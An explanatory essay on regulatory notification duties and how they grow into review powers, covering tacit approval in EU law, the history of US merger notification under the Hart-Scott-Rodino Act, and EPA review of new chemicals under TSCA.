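# Notification duties without a planned response, and how they become review powers

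## What does a duty to notify require, and what does it leave out?

A notification duty requires someone, by law or agreement, to tell a public agency about an activity before or soon after it begins. Such duties are among the most common tools of regulation. Companies notify competition authorities of mergers, manufacturers notify environmental agencies of new chemicals, and builders notify aviation authorities of tall structures. In the last few years, governments have begun to ask the same of developers of the most capable AI models. These duties require much the same of the notifier, who sends a form to an agency by a set date. They differ in what the agency may or must do after receiving it, and some statutes contain no rule about that.

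Suppose a law requires only that anyone planning a certain risky project notify the agency before starting. A company sends a complete and truthful notice on Monday and starts on Tuesday. In between, the agency's staff could lawfully have read the notice and asked the company questions, which it was free to leave unanswered. They could have alerted another authority, if confidentiality rules allowed it. Had the notice revealed a breach of some other law, they could have acted under that law. They could not have ordered the company to wait, and the company broke no rule by starting.

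If the law also bars anyone from starting within thirty days of the notice, Tuesday's start becomes unlawful, whatever the agency thinks of the project. But the company may begin on the thirty-first day, and if the law gives the agency no grounds or means to object, the delay only gives it time to read the notice.

### The parts of a notification scheme

Most of the examples in the table below come from three bodies of rules. In Britain, *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* govern work with radiation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives notices of tall structures under a scheme that Judge Henderson described for the federal appeals court in Washington in *BFI Waste Systems of North America, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002). European Union institutions work under a large and uneven collection of deadlines, which *Silence of the EU authorities*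 (Athanasiadou and Eliantonio, 2020) catalogued.

| Element | What it settles | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which activities the duty covers | A landfill rising more than 200 feet above the ground | Judge Henderson |
| Content | What the notifier must disclose | A standard FAA form, from which staff judge the possible hazard to aircraft | Judge Henderson |
| Timing | When the notice must arrive | Before an employer first begins the radiation work | *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* |
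| Waiting period | How long the notifier must then hold off | Merging firms wait while the European Commission takes up to 25 working days for a first examination | Athanasiadou and Eliantonio |
| Silence rule | What follows if the agency does nothing by the deadline | An EU official may publish a text about the Union's work if superiors raise no objection within 30 working days | Athanasiadou and Eliantonio |
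| Information demand | Whether the agency can require more evidence | The British authority may order further particulars by a date it sets | *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* |
| Decision standard | What the agency must find before it objects | A "clear showing" of substantial adverse effect on air navigation | Judge Henderson |
| Stop power | Whether the agency can block, suspend, condition or reverse the activity | The British authority may revoke a consent in writing at any time | *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* |
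| Penalty | What happens to those who do not file | A British employer who fails to notify commits an offence | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 |

Trigger, content, timing and penalty concern the notifier. The remaining elements shape the response protocol, which fixes in advance who reads a notice, by when and against what standard, and what measures the agency can then take. The law in the Monday example had a trigger and a rule on timing but no response protocol.

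### From a record to a licence

Schemes built from these parts range from a simple record to a full licence. In the lightest, the agency only keeps the notice on file. Adding a waiting period gives officials time to examine the project, but it goes ahead afterwards unless another law prevents it. If the scheme also includes a decision standard and a stop power, the agency can object within the period, and the project proceeds if it does not. Under a clearance scheme, the project may not start until the agency has made an affirmative determination about that particular project. A licence usually adds continuing control because it carries conditions, may expire, and may be withdrawn after the work has begun.

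British radiation law combines several of these steps in one instrument and sorts activities among them by danger. According to BIR's summary for hospital staff, *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 Notification, Registration and Consent* (2025), employers notify low-risk work, register medium-risk work and obtain consent for high-risk work. An employer who has notified may begin at once. The regulator can demand further details, and can require them before each new occasion of the work, but the notification rule gives it no power to refuse. Where registration or consent is required, the employer may not legally start until the regulator has issued the document. The regulator may attach conditions or a time limit, and the employer may appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, revocation or condition. Consent covers a closed list of practices, including industrial radiography and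 giving radioactive substances to patients.

The amount of work a tier involves can change without a change in its legal form. The regulations let the regulator set the details of the registration procedure "from time to time". According to the Society of Radiographers' *Working with ionising radiations* (2023), the Health and Safety Executive began in October 2023 to ask applicants for registration about the extent and purpose of their work, and to ask for a safety assessment from those applying for consent. An agency can often lengthen a form in this way, but it usually cannot give itself the power to refuse an application.

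American scholarship covers the same range, starting from permits. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant after gathering facts about the case, from general permits, which it writes for a whole category of activity without a particular applicant in mind. Some general permits let a firm go ahead simply by registering its intent, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. In routine use, such a permit is hard to distinguish from a notification duty. But a permit allows conduct that the law otherwise forbids, while a bare notification duty applies to conduct that is already lawful. This difference matters when something goes wrong and the agency wants the activity to stop.

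Small changes to a scheme's parts can move it far along this range. A deadline is less firm if requests for information pause it. For instance, the European Food Safety Authority must "endeavour" to give its opinion on a genetically modified food within six months, but Athanasiadou and Eliantonio point out that a request for more data extends the period, and the legislation puts no limit on the extension.

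The rule on what silence means matters more than any other part of a notification duty. When an EU official wants to publish a text, superiors who wish to prevent it must show within 30 working days that it could seriously prejudice the Union's legitimate interests. Otherwise the official is free to publish. If silence meant refusal instead, and the rest of the rule stayed the same, the official would need permission to publish, and a superior could withhold it by not opening the file, without ever having to show any prejudice. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio read the existing rule as a way of keeping a restriction on free expression proportionate. The same regulations apply the opposite rule to nearly all other staff requests, treating four months without an answer as a refusal.

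### Administrative silence

Lawyers call an agency's failure to answer in time administrative silence. In *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma distinguish two ways the law can treat it. Under a positive fiction, usually called tacit approval, silence counts as approval. Under a negative fiction, usually called tacit refusal, silence counts as a rejection, which the applicant may then challenge. They write that no legal system relies on only one of the two.

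Legislatures also sometimes set a deadline without attaching a consequence, whether by oversight or by choice. In EU law, silence then counts as neither approval nor refusal. The applicant can sue the institution for failing to act, but only if the institution had a duty to act, and a late decision is normally still valid. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio give anti-dumping investigations as an exception, because the Commission can no longer make a valid decision after the deadline.

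These rules determine who bears the consequences when an agency is slow. Under tacit refusal, the applicant loses time and must start an appeal to get an answer. Under tacit approval, the project goes ahead unexamined, so the risk falls on whoever would suffer if it turned out to be dangerous. Tacit approval can also be harder to reverse. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a Spanish authority that decides after the deadline must confirm a tacit approval, but it can still grant an application that was tacitly refused. A missed deadline in Spain can therefore deprive the public of its only chance to object to a project.

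EU legislation has mostly followed that logic. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio found tacit approval where the activity posed no risk to health or the environment, as with mergers, state aid and staff publications. They found none in the authorisation of medicines, pesticides or genetically modified organisms. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Justice made a similar idea a legal requirement for national authorities. In Flanders and Wallonia, silence on a request for environmental consent counted as refusal at the first level and as approval on appeal. The Court held that five directives, on subjects from waste to the assessment of large projects, required the authorities to examine every request individually, and that tacit authorisation did not meet this requirement.

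The Flemish government told the Commission that tacit approvals were rare because officials knew a missed deadline would mean approval, and so examined every file thoroughly. That may well have been true in Flanders, but the incentive works only if the agency has enough staff to meet the deadline. The Court's reasoning also did not depend on how often the system failed.

When the Commission proposed tacit authorisation for service businesses, it was heavily criticised, as De Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) describe. In December 2025 the Commission proposed it again, this time for energy projects and with an exception for environmental decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Grids Package*. Long delays are a serious problem for these projects. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a transmission line takes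 around ten years to complete, with more than half of that time spent on permits, and permitting for renewable projects takes up to nine years. EREF (2026), the federation of renewable energy producers, wanted binding tacit approval. Eurelectric (2026), which represents network operators as well as developers, wanted it removed for grid connections, because someone has to verify that a connection is technically safe. National governments feared losing power to Brussels, Euronews (2026) reported.

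The Council's June text made tacit approval optional for member states. The Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026) announced the provisional agreement of 18 November, which lets member states apply tacit approval to intermediate steps, according to Joule Post's *EU Renewable Energy Permitting Deal Cuts Waits* (2026). The Council had listed inadequate staffing in the permitting authorities among the causes of delay. Tacit approval does not directly address this, since it only determines what happens to files that nobody had time to read.

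### What a bare notice can and cannot do

A notice is still useful without a response protocol. It records who is doing what and where, which inspectors and emergency services may need at short notice. Officials can learn of a new kind of activity while it is still rare. The notice also documents what the notifier knew and when, so a company that described a hazard in its filing cannot later claim not to have known about it. After several years of notices, a legislature can use that data to set thresholds in a stricter law. Defenders also claim a deterrent effect, since some people will improve or drop a plan rather than describe it to a regulator. That is plausible but hard to measure, because people who abandon a plan don't file a notice.

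People who favour light schemes often find the FAA's experience encouraging, because the agency has influence without any power to stop construction. The FAA acknowledges in its handbook, *Part 2. Objects Affecting Navigable Airspace*, that the notice statute gives it no specific authority to control how owners use their land. Under *FAR Part 77 Safe Efficient Use and Preservation of Navigable Airspace* (2020), it uses a notice to judge whether a structure would endanger aircraft and what marking and lighting to recommend. In 1999 it declared that a landfill two miles from Denver International Airport would be a hazard if the waste company BFI raised it from 119 feet to 276, as planned. Judge Henderson, quoting an earlier case, wrote that the finding had "no enforceable legal effect". But such a finding can make it harder to get insurance, finance or local approval, and the city had reserved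 the right to reopen its permission for the landfill if the FAA saw a problem. The court therefore let BFI sue, and ruled against the FAA for failing to invite comments or to negotiate with the company. In another case, Judge Rogers described a federal lease that required the developer of an offshore wind farm to obtain the FAA's finding, and comply with any mitigation measures, before building.

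But the FAA scheme goes well beyond notice. The agency has a standard to apply, must study doubtful cases, and issues a finding. Insurers, lenders and city councils act on that finding, and they would have nothing to act on if the agency simply filed the notice.

Critics of bare notices argue that they give false reassurance, because officials can file them without reviewing the project. When a company truthfully announces that it has notified the regulator, many people will assume that somebody has checked the project and found it acceptable, which may weaken the pressure for a real review. Notices also create work for the notifiers who prepare them and the officials who store them. In 2016, the EU abolished its general duty to notify the processing of personal data because the duty had imposed costs without always improving protection.

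A bare notice also creates a problem of responsibility, because after an accident the file will show that the state knew. The state may still not be legally liable. In EU law, an institution's inaction is unlawful only where it had a duty to act, and a bare notice creates no such duty. Injured people may therefore have no claim against the agency, even though its head has to explain to a parliament why nobody read the notice. Officials who foresee this have reason to avoid receiving notices, or to look for borrowed authority, a power written for some other purpose that they can use against the project.

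The strength of these objections depends largely on how quickly the harm would occur and whether it could be reversed. A notice may be all the regulator needs for low-risk radiation work, where an inspector can visit next month and order improvements, but it is a poor safeguard where the damage could be done within days.

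## How did merger filings become merger review?

A merger rarely causes harm within days, but it is very hard to reverse. Once two firms have combined their plants, staff and customer lists, a court that finds the merger unlawful has to rebuild a competitor that no longer exists. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act has prohibited anticompetitive mergers since 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce it, but for decades neither could count on hearing about a merger before it closed. The FTC created a notification duty in the late 1960s, and Congress replaced it with a much stronger one in 1976. Both left the legal test for an unlawful merger unchanged, so they differed mainly in what the agencies could do with a notice.

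### Notice without a wait

Merger notification was an old idea by then. According to an FTC history, a 1908 bill would have required large firms to give advance notice of mergers and let the government disapprove them, but it did not become law. President Eisenhower and several FTC chairs asked for a notification law from 1956 on, also without success.

The FTC then turned to its existing investigative power to make companies file "special reports". In 1967 it used this power to require 60 days' notice of certain mergers, at first in food distribution and cement. In 1969 it extended the programme to large mergers generally. Any company under its jurisdiction with $250 million or more in assets or sales had to report when buying one with $10 million or more. Critics disputed the FTC's power to require these reports, and in 1974 it began to relax the requirements. Companies now had to report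 within ten days of agreeing in principle to merge, rather than 60 days before closing.

The programme required companies to give 60 days' notice of a merger, but the FTC could not make them wait. Baer (1996), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, called this a major problem in a speech marking twenty years of the law that replaced the programme.

To stop a merger before it closed, the government needed a preliminary injunction from a federal court, and for that it needed evidence about the companies' products, prices and competitors. The merging companies held much of that evidence but had no reason to hand it over quickly, and they could close as soon as they were ready, even if FTC staff were still reviewing the file. After closing, they benefited even more from delay, because they kept the merged business's profits until the litigation ended. DOJ also had trouble getting evidence.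 Before 1976 it could send investigative demands only to suspected violators, so it could not use them to make customers or competitors explain how a market worked.

### The record before Congress

*United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* dominated the debate. El Paso was the only supplier of natural gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline had spare gas and wanted to sell it there, and El Paso bought the company. DOJ sued after the purchase. Seven years later the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the pipeline company "without delay", but the divestiture took another ten years. By the FTC's count, the case went to the Supreme Court eight times. Baer cites an estimate that El Paso earned $10 million for every year it kept the company.

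El Paso was an extreme case, but Baer also cites a study of all government merger challenges from 1956 to 1971. The government asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50 of the 167 cases. Baer infers that officials failed to detect close to 70% of the problematic mergers in time to seek one. That may be too strong, because the study's count does not show why the government did not ask in the other 117. In some of them, officials may have known about the merger but lacked the evidence to go to court. Most of those years also came before the 1969 programme, so the figures are better evidence of what happened without notices than of what happened when there were notices with no planned response.

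Winning in court often achieved little. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly this period, but *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (Elzinga 1969) questioned the value of these wins. In his dissertation on antimerger relief, Elzinga examined 39 cases and judged the relief successful in 6, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. When he also considered how long the relief had taken, he rated more than three-quarters of the cases unsuccessful. On average, five and a half years passed between the acquisition and the divestiture.

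Baer puts Elzinga's failure rate at 90%, which presumably reflects the stricter count. Baer also notes that of the four cases that still passed, three were mergers that the government had stopped before closing, and the fourth was a purchase of stock. This evidence comes from very few cases and one economist's ratings, but it fits what Congress heard from other witnesses. It suggests that the government needed time before closing more than it needed a stricter legal standard.

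### How the 1976 Act works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976, usually called HSR, gave the agencies that time. Under the statute, which Applied Antitrust's *Unit 3 DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* reproduces, a merger above a certain size goes through these steps:

1. Both companies file a form with both agencies. If the deal needs a closer look, the agencies agree which of them will investigate.
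2. The companies wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. The agencies can end the wait early.
3. Before the wait ends, the investigating agency can issue a "second request", which is a demand for more documents and data.
4. After a second request, the companies must wait until they have substantially complied with it and then for up to 30 more days (20 when Baer spoke). Only a court can impose a longer wait, although the companies can agree to one.
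5. If the agency still objects, it asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction. If it does nothing, the companies may close.

Step 4 reversed the old system's incentives, because a company that answers slowly now delays its own merger. Baer reported that the agencies got cooperation they rarely saw in investigations after closing. Congress also anticipated that an agency might abuse the rule by never accepting a response as complete, so "substantial" compliance is enough, and a company that thinks a request is excessive can petition a senior official who is not responsible for the case.

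The Act also penalizes companies that never file and those that file but fail to wait. The maximum penalty was originally $10,000 for each day of violation and had risen with inflation to $53,088 by 2025. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily business before the deal closed.

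Step 5 separates HSR from a licence, though the bill's sponsors had wanted something closer to one. According to Latimer's *Premerger Notification* (1979), the original bill would have let the government delay a merger until a court ruled on its legality, just by certifying to the court that the public interest required the delay. The Antitrust Division called this automatic stay "crucial", but the Ford administration opposed it, several senators filibustered, and Congress removed it. Representative Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, explained that delays of many months might have killed most mergers.

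The agency therefore has to persuade a judge, and it sometimes fails. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy the only other company with a clinical trial under way for a particular heart device, and in January 2026 a federal court granted the FTC an injunction. The FTC lost the case it filed in March 2025 against GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, although it says the suit prompted GTCR to sell part of its existing coatings business.

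If the agency misses its deadline or decides not to sue, the merger can go ahead. This is weak tacit approval, because the Act lets the government challenge the merger later. The agencies rarely do so, though in 2021 the FTC began sending letters warning some companies that they would be closing at their own risk.

Baer's preferred example was another pipeline case. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying natural gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of Kern River, its one potential competitor. Before the deal closed, FTC staff found evidence that the threat of competition was already lowering prices. The Commission authorised a suit, and the companies abandoned the deal within months. Baer chose the case because it makes the law look good, but the contrast with the 17 years El Paso took is still striking.

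The Act did not make every remedy work, however. The agencies often let a merger proceed on condition that the companies sell part of the business. The FTC (1999) studied such orders issued from 1990 to 1994 because some of the divestitures had failed to achieve their purpose. A waiting period gives the agency time to design a remedy, but the remedy still depends on someone running the divested business successfully.

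### From filings to challenges

Companies reported 861 transactions in fiscal 1979, the first full year of the programme, and 3,087 in fiscal 1996. The newest annual report lists 2,006 for fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The agencies could issue a second request in 1,944 of these. Of those, they opened an initial investigation in 189 (9.7%) and issued 41 second requests (2.1%). Second requests were more common for larger deals, and about a fifth of those worth over $10 billion received one.

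The agencies took enforcement action against 18 mergers in the same year. They went to court without an agreed settlement in five cases and filed or published a settlement at the outset in five others. Companies abandoned four deals and restructured another four after hearing the agencies' concerns. Most challenged mergers therefore never reach a court judgment, but the negotiations depend on what both sides expect a judge to do.

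The statute guarantees officials an opportunity to object but doesn't set how often they must use it, so the number of challenges also depends on who runs the agencies. Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026), in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*, compare these figures with those for fiscal 2024, when the agencies issued 59 second requests and took action against 32 mergers. Filings barely changed between the two years, but settlements rose from two to seven, which the three lawyers attribute to the new administration's greater willingness to accept remedies.

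### Runaway regulation?

Latimer, a Washington lawyer, thought the programme was already out of control after six months. The FTC had written 100,000 words of rules to implement about 2,000 words of notification provisions in the statute. Some of these rules extended the duty to notify in ways he thought Congress never intended. For example, the FTC exempted purchases of assets worth $10 million or less, but "worth" could mean fair market value rather than the price paid. A large company therefore had to value the assets formally even when the price was far below the limit.

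Latimer also pointed out that a Senate committee had predicted fewer than 100 reportable transactions a year, but the agencies had received 560 in just over six months. He thought most of these had no competitive significance, and that both companies and officials were paying to process "largely meaningless paper".

Latimer's most serious objection was that a company disputing a demand for documents risked losing its merger while a court considered whether the company had substantially complied. He expected most executives to give in, even when the agency wanted confidential advice from their lawyers. If they did, the FTC could gain through the second request much of the power that Congress had denied it by removing the automatic stay.

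Baer answered the same kinds of criticism in 1996, after nearly two decades of experience with the rules. He admitted that they were complicated but argued that simpler ones would let companies avoid filing by changing the structure of a deal. The agencies had also reduced the burden. A 1979 exemption for very small transactions had cut filings by about 20%, and a new standard version of the second request had cut the volume of documents companies produced by 40%. He estimated that two FTC settlements, over prescription drugs and money transfers, could save consumers up to $60 million a year, at a time when the Commission's whole antitrust budget was under $50 million.

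These are an enforcer's estimates of the value of his own cases, and the comparison leaves out what companies spent on filing. But Baer had a good answer to the complaint about volume. Officials need to see many harmless mergers to find the harmful ones, because they can seldom tell them apart before looking at the facts.

He conceded that the agencies had some leverage, but his claim that critics overstated it was less convincing. In twenty years, federal courts had only once had to decide whether a company had substantially complied, and nobody had used the FTC's internal appeal procedure in its first two years. This could mean that the staff made reasonable demands, or that companies were unwilling to risk a deal by fighting, as Latimer had predicted.

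### What happened when the duty shrank

Latimer's simplest remedy was to raise the threshold so that fewer companies had to file. Congress eventually did this in an amendment that took effect in 2001. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, the amendment raised the minimum size of a reportable transaction from $15 million to $50 million, to be adjusted over time, and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares bought. By 2025 the minimum was $126.4 million. The agencies could still sue to stop an illegal merger that fell under the new threshold, but they no longer received a notice or had a guaranteed period in which to act.

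This makes the amendment a useful test of what notification does. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used a difference-in-differences design, which here compared changes over the same period in mergers that the amendment had newly exempted and mergers whose status had not changed. A general boom or slump in mergers should affect both groups, so subtracting one change from the other helps to isolate the effect of the exemption.

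Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero. The agencies kept their legal power over these deals but hardly used it without notices. Newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. This result gives some support to the deterrence argument for notification duties.

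Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not show harm to competition. The objection is fair because a merger between two competitors may raise prices, but it may also lower costs or have no noticeable effect in a market with many other sellers. Counting such mergers therefore does not show how many were harmful.

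Later research on US dialysis clinics partly fills the gap. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, dialysis mergers that were exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. The ratio of benefits to costs is unlikely to be as good in most industries, because dialysis patients need treatment close to home and even a small purchase can remove their only alternative.

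The 2001 amendment removed the notice and the waiting period together, so Wollmann's study cannot show how much each contributed. The FTC's experience before 1976 suggests that the notice alone would have achieved much less, but nobody has measured the difference in the same way.

### The dispute over the form

The agencies have also tried to learn more from the first filing. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2023) proposed the first large-scale redesign of the form since the 1970s. It argued that 30 days was extremely short for staff to check the filing, analyse the markets, settle which agency would investigate and get a decision from senior officials on a second request. The form often left out basic facts about how the two companies' businesses were related, so staff had to search public sources and hope that customers and competitors would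 talk to them voluntarily. Many foreign authorities already required merging companies to supply this kind of information.

The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 144 hours under the proposal, up from 37. After criticism, it adopted a reduced version in October 2024 that dropped the planned questions about employees and the demand for draft documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) lists some of the requirements that remained. Companies had to describe their supply relationships, products still in development, certain acquisitions from the previous five years, and the people or investors who could influence the merged firm. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two commissioners who had criticised the original proposal, voted for the reduced version.

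Accounts of the final burden differ. The Congressional Research Service gives an average of 68 hours per filing. But National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) reports that, according to the FTC, the rule more than tripled the time and expense of filing. The two figures would nearly agree if 68 hours were the increase rather than the total.

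The new form took effect on 10 February 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had already sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. The statute lets the FTC require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" to judge whether a merger may be illegal. The judge read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs, which the government had put at about $139 million a year. He found that the FTC had not identified any illegal merger in 46 years that the old form missed and the new one would have caught. He also noted that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, so nearly all filers would pay to provide information that officials might use in a few cases. He found, too, that the FTC had not properly considered cheaper options, such as voluntary submissions or more targeted second requests.

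The first of these findings sets a difficult test, because an agency often knows little about the illegal mergers it has missed. The agency could have looked for some, for instance by studying deals it cleared within 30 days that later led to higher prices. The point about the 92% is weaker, since any screening system collects information on many harmless cases to find a few harmful ones. But the argument about alternatives is strong, because HSR already lets the agencies demand more information from the companies that worry them. Lengthening a form is usually the easiest way for an agency to strengthen a notification duty, but the ruling shows that the agency may need evidence that the old form was failing.

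The FTC appealed, but in March 2026 the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal. The agencies returned to the old form, although companies may still use the new one. Both agencies maintain that the old form is insufficient, and in March they asked the public how to improve the new one. In May the appeals court paused the case until the end of the year so that the agencies could consider another rule, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules* (2026). The FTC aimed to publish a proposal by then. Even if it does, DLA Piper (2026) expects the old form to stay in use for a considerable period, because the public must have time to comment before a new rule takes effect.

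## What changed when new chemicals needed a decision?

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, the same year as HSR, with similar rules for new chemicals. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and then wait, and if EPA did nothing, the company could start. But HSR also let the antitrust agencies demand more evidence and keep a merger on hold until it arrived. EPA had no comparable power. It had to make formal findings about a chemical's possible risk or likely exposure before it could make a company test it. This limited what EPA could do with the notices until 2016, when Congress amended the law to require a decision on each one.

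### Ninety days' notice, no required tests

Section 5 of TSCA requires a company to file a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on EPA's inventory of chemicals in commerce. A similar duty applies to a chemical already on the inventory if EPA has declared by rule that a particular use is a "significant new use". EPA can extend the 90 days to 180 for good cause.

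Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the notice must describe the chemical, its uses and the likely exposure to it, as far as the company knows or can reasonably find out. The company must also submit any health and environmental data it already has. It does not have to produce new data, nor did it under the 1976 law.

Companies therefore had little reason to test a chemical before filing, because any study that showed harm had to go into the notice and might lead to restrictions. EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. For the rest, EPA staff predicted a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure.

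According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination on about 20% of submissions before 2016. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review, and the companies were free to sell the chemicals. EPA staff typically discussed a notice within its first three weeks, so they had usually looked at the dropped chemicals. Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 amendments as a congressional aide and ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. She told a hearing in March 2026 that EPA was sometimes reasonably confident that a dropped chemical was safe, and that at other times the 90 days ran out (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). She did not say how often each happened.

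### The bind over test data

The 1976 law let EPA restrict a chemical while waiting for better data, but only if the agency found that the available information was insufficient for a reasoned evaluation. EPA also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that the company would make it in substantial quantities and substantial exposure or release was likely.

EPA could easily show that it had insufficient information when a notice contained no test data. But to find that the chemical might be dangerous, it needed some evidence of harm, and the best evidence would have come from the tests it was trying to obtain. The alternative finding about quantity and exposure helped with chemicals that companies planned to make in bulk, but was little use for a chemical that might be highly toxic in small amounts.

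EPA also could not impose a disputed order by itself. It had to propose the order at least 45 days before the review period ended, so in a standard review it had only half the period to do so. If the company filed objections, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction. The antitrust agencies also have to go to court, but by then they have the companies' documents.

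### Consent orders and withdrawn notices

EPA still obtained many restrictions by negotiating. When staff had concerns about a chemical, they could tell the company that they were considering an order. A company that resisted risked a review of up to 180 days and perhaps a lawsuit, so signing a consent order often made more sense. Such an order might require protective equipment, limit releases to water, or require tests once production reached a certain volume. Other companies withdrew their notices instead.

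EPA's *Status of Pre-Manufacture Notices reviewed under Section 5* lists some milder outcomes under the old law. EPA could drop a case but send the company a letter describing its concerns. It could also let the proposed use go ahead while adopting a rule that restricted releases or exposure.

By 2005, according to the GAO audit, these methods had led to some action to reduce risk for over 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or about 11%. That is a respectable result for an agency with such weak formal powers. But EPA negotiated mainly over chemicals that already looked suspicious, and a chemical could look harmless because nobody had tested it. The audit figures therefore cannot show how many of the remaining chemicals deserved restrictions.

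### A finding on every notice

Since 2016, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act has required EPA to review every notice and make one of five findings. A company may not start production until EPA has made a finding and taken the action that finding requires. Congress had made the same change for new drugs in 1962.

| EPA's finding | What EPA must do | What the company may do |
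|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Ban or limit it by order, or by a proposed rule that takes effect on publication | Only what the order or rule allows |
| The available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order that bans or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk | Start only in compliance with the order |
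| Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue the same kind of order | Start only in compliance with the order |
| The company will make substantial quantities, and substantial release or human exposure is likely or possible | Issue the same kind of order | Start only in compliance with the order |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish the finding | Start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains |

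When EPA judges whether a risk is unreasonable, it must ignore costs and consider groups that are especially exposed or susceptible. According to EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the orders can include testing requirements.

The amendments require EPA to issue an order whenever the information on a new chemical is insufficient. Previously, insufficient information was only one of two conditions for an order. A company with no data can still file a valid notice, but it can no longer expect to benefit from the missing data. EPA can also issue the order without first winning an injunction.

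Under the new rule, a company must wait for EPA's finding even if the review period ends without one. EPA must still make the finding, and it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay. The refund gives EPA a small incentive to be on time, but it also takes money from a programme that may be late because it is short of money.

An order binds only the company that filed the notice. Once production begins and the chemical joins the inventory, other companies could make it without the same limits. EPA must therefore consider a significant new use rule within 90 days of an order. Such a rule would require anyone planning to depart from those limits to file a notice first. If EPA decides against a rule, it must publish its reasons.

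### One chemical under two laws

Imagine a company that wants to make 40 tonnes a year of a new industrial paint additive. It has run no toxicity tests. Part of the additive's molecule loosely resembles a substance that damages the lungs when workers inhale it as a spray. The company files its notice on 1 March.

Under the 1976 law, EPA's staff discuss the additive in the third week of March. They could propose an order, but they would have to argue that a loose resemblance shows a possible unreasonable risk, and the company might object. They might persuade the company to accept a consent order requiring respirators. If not, they drop the case, possibly with a letter recommending better ventilation, and the company starts production on 30 May. If the staff are too busy to finish the review, the company starts on the same day without the letter.

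Under the amended law, if EPA staff find that they lack the information for a reasoned evaluation, the agency must issue an order. The order might allow production with respirators and enclosed spraying while the company pays for an inhalation study. If the study shows no harm, EPA can relax or revoke the limits. In the meantime, a new use rule could require a competitor to file its own notice before putting the additive in household spray paint.

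This time, if the staff are too busy to decide by 30 May, the company gets its fee back but still cannot sell the additive. The wait protects workers if the additive is harmful, but if it is harmless, the company loses sales and its customers keep using whatever the additive would have replaced.

### The backlog

EPA nearly always misses the 90-day deadline. In February 2023, GAO reported that EPA typically finished within 90 days less than 10% of the time among reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. According to the National Law Review, the audit covered 1,163 reviews, and between 53% and 90% of them took at least 181 days, which is longer than the extended review period. Delay was much less visible under the old law, because a review usually ended when the 90 days ran out.

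EPA had 427 notices under review on 1 April 2025. Nearly a third were waiting for the company. In 55 cases EPA needed more information, and in 81 it had prepared an order that the company had not yet signed. The American Chemistry Council, the main association of US chemical manufacturers, counted 446 new chemicals under review on 23 January 2026. Of these, 409 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year.

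The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports 571 pending submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. This total apparently includes exemption applications. EPA's comparable figure for April 2025 was 564, so the queue has barely changed in over a year.

EPA has a backlog even though companies are filing fewer notices. Filings fell from 450 in fiscal 2017 to 192 in fiscal 2024, but the number of cases EPA completed also fell, from 485 in fiscal 2017 to 145 in 2023, before rising to 216 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, EPA would take about two years to clear the 427 notices pending in April 2025, even if no more arrived.

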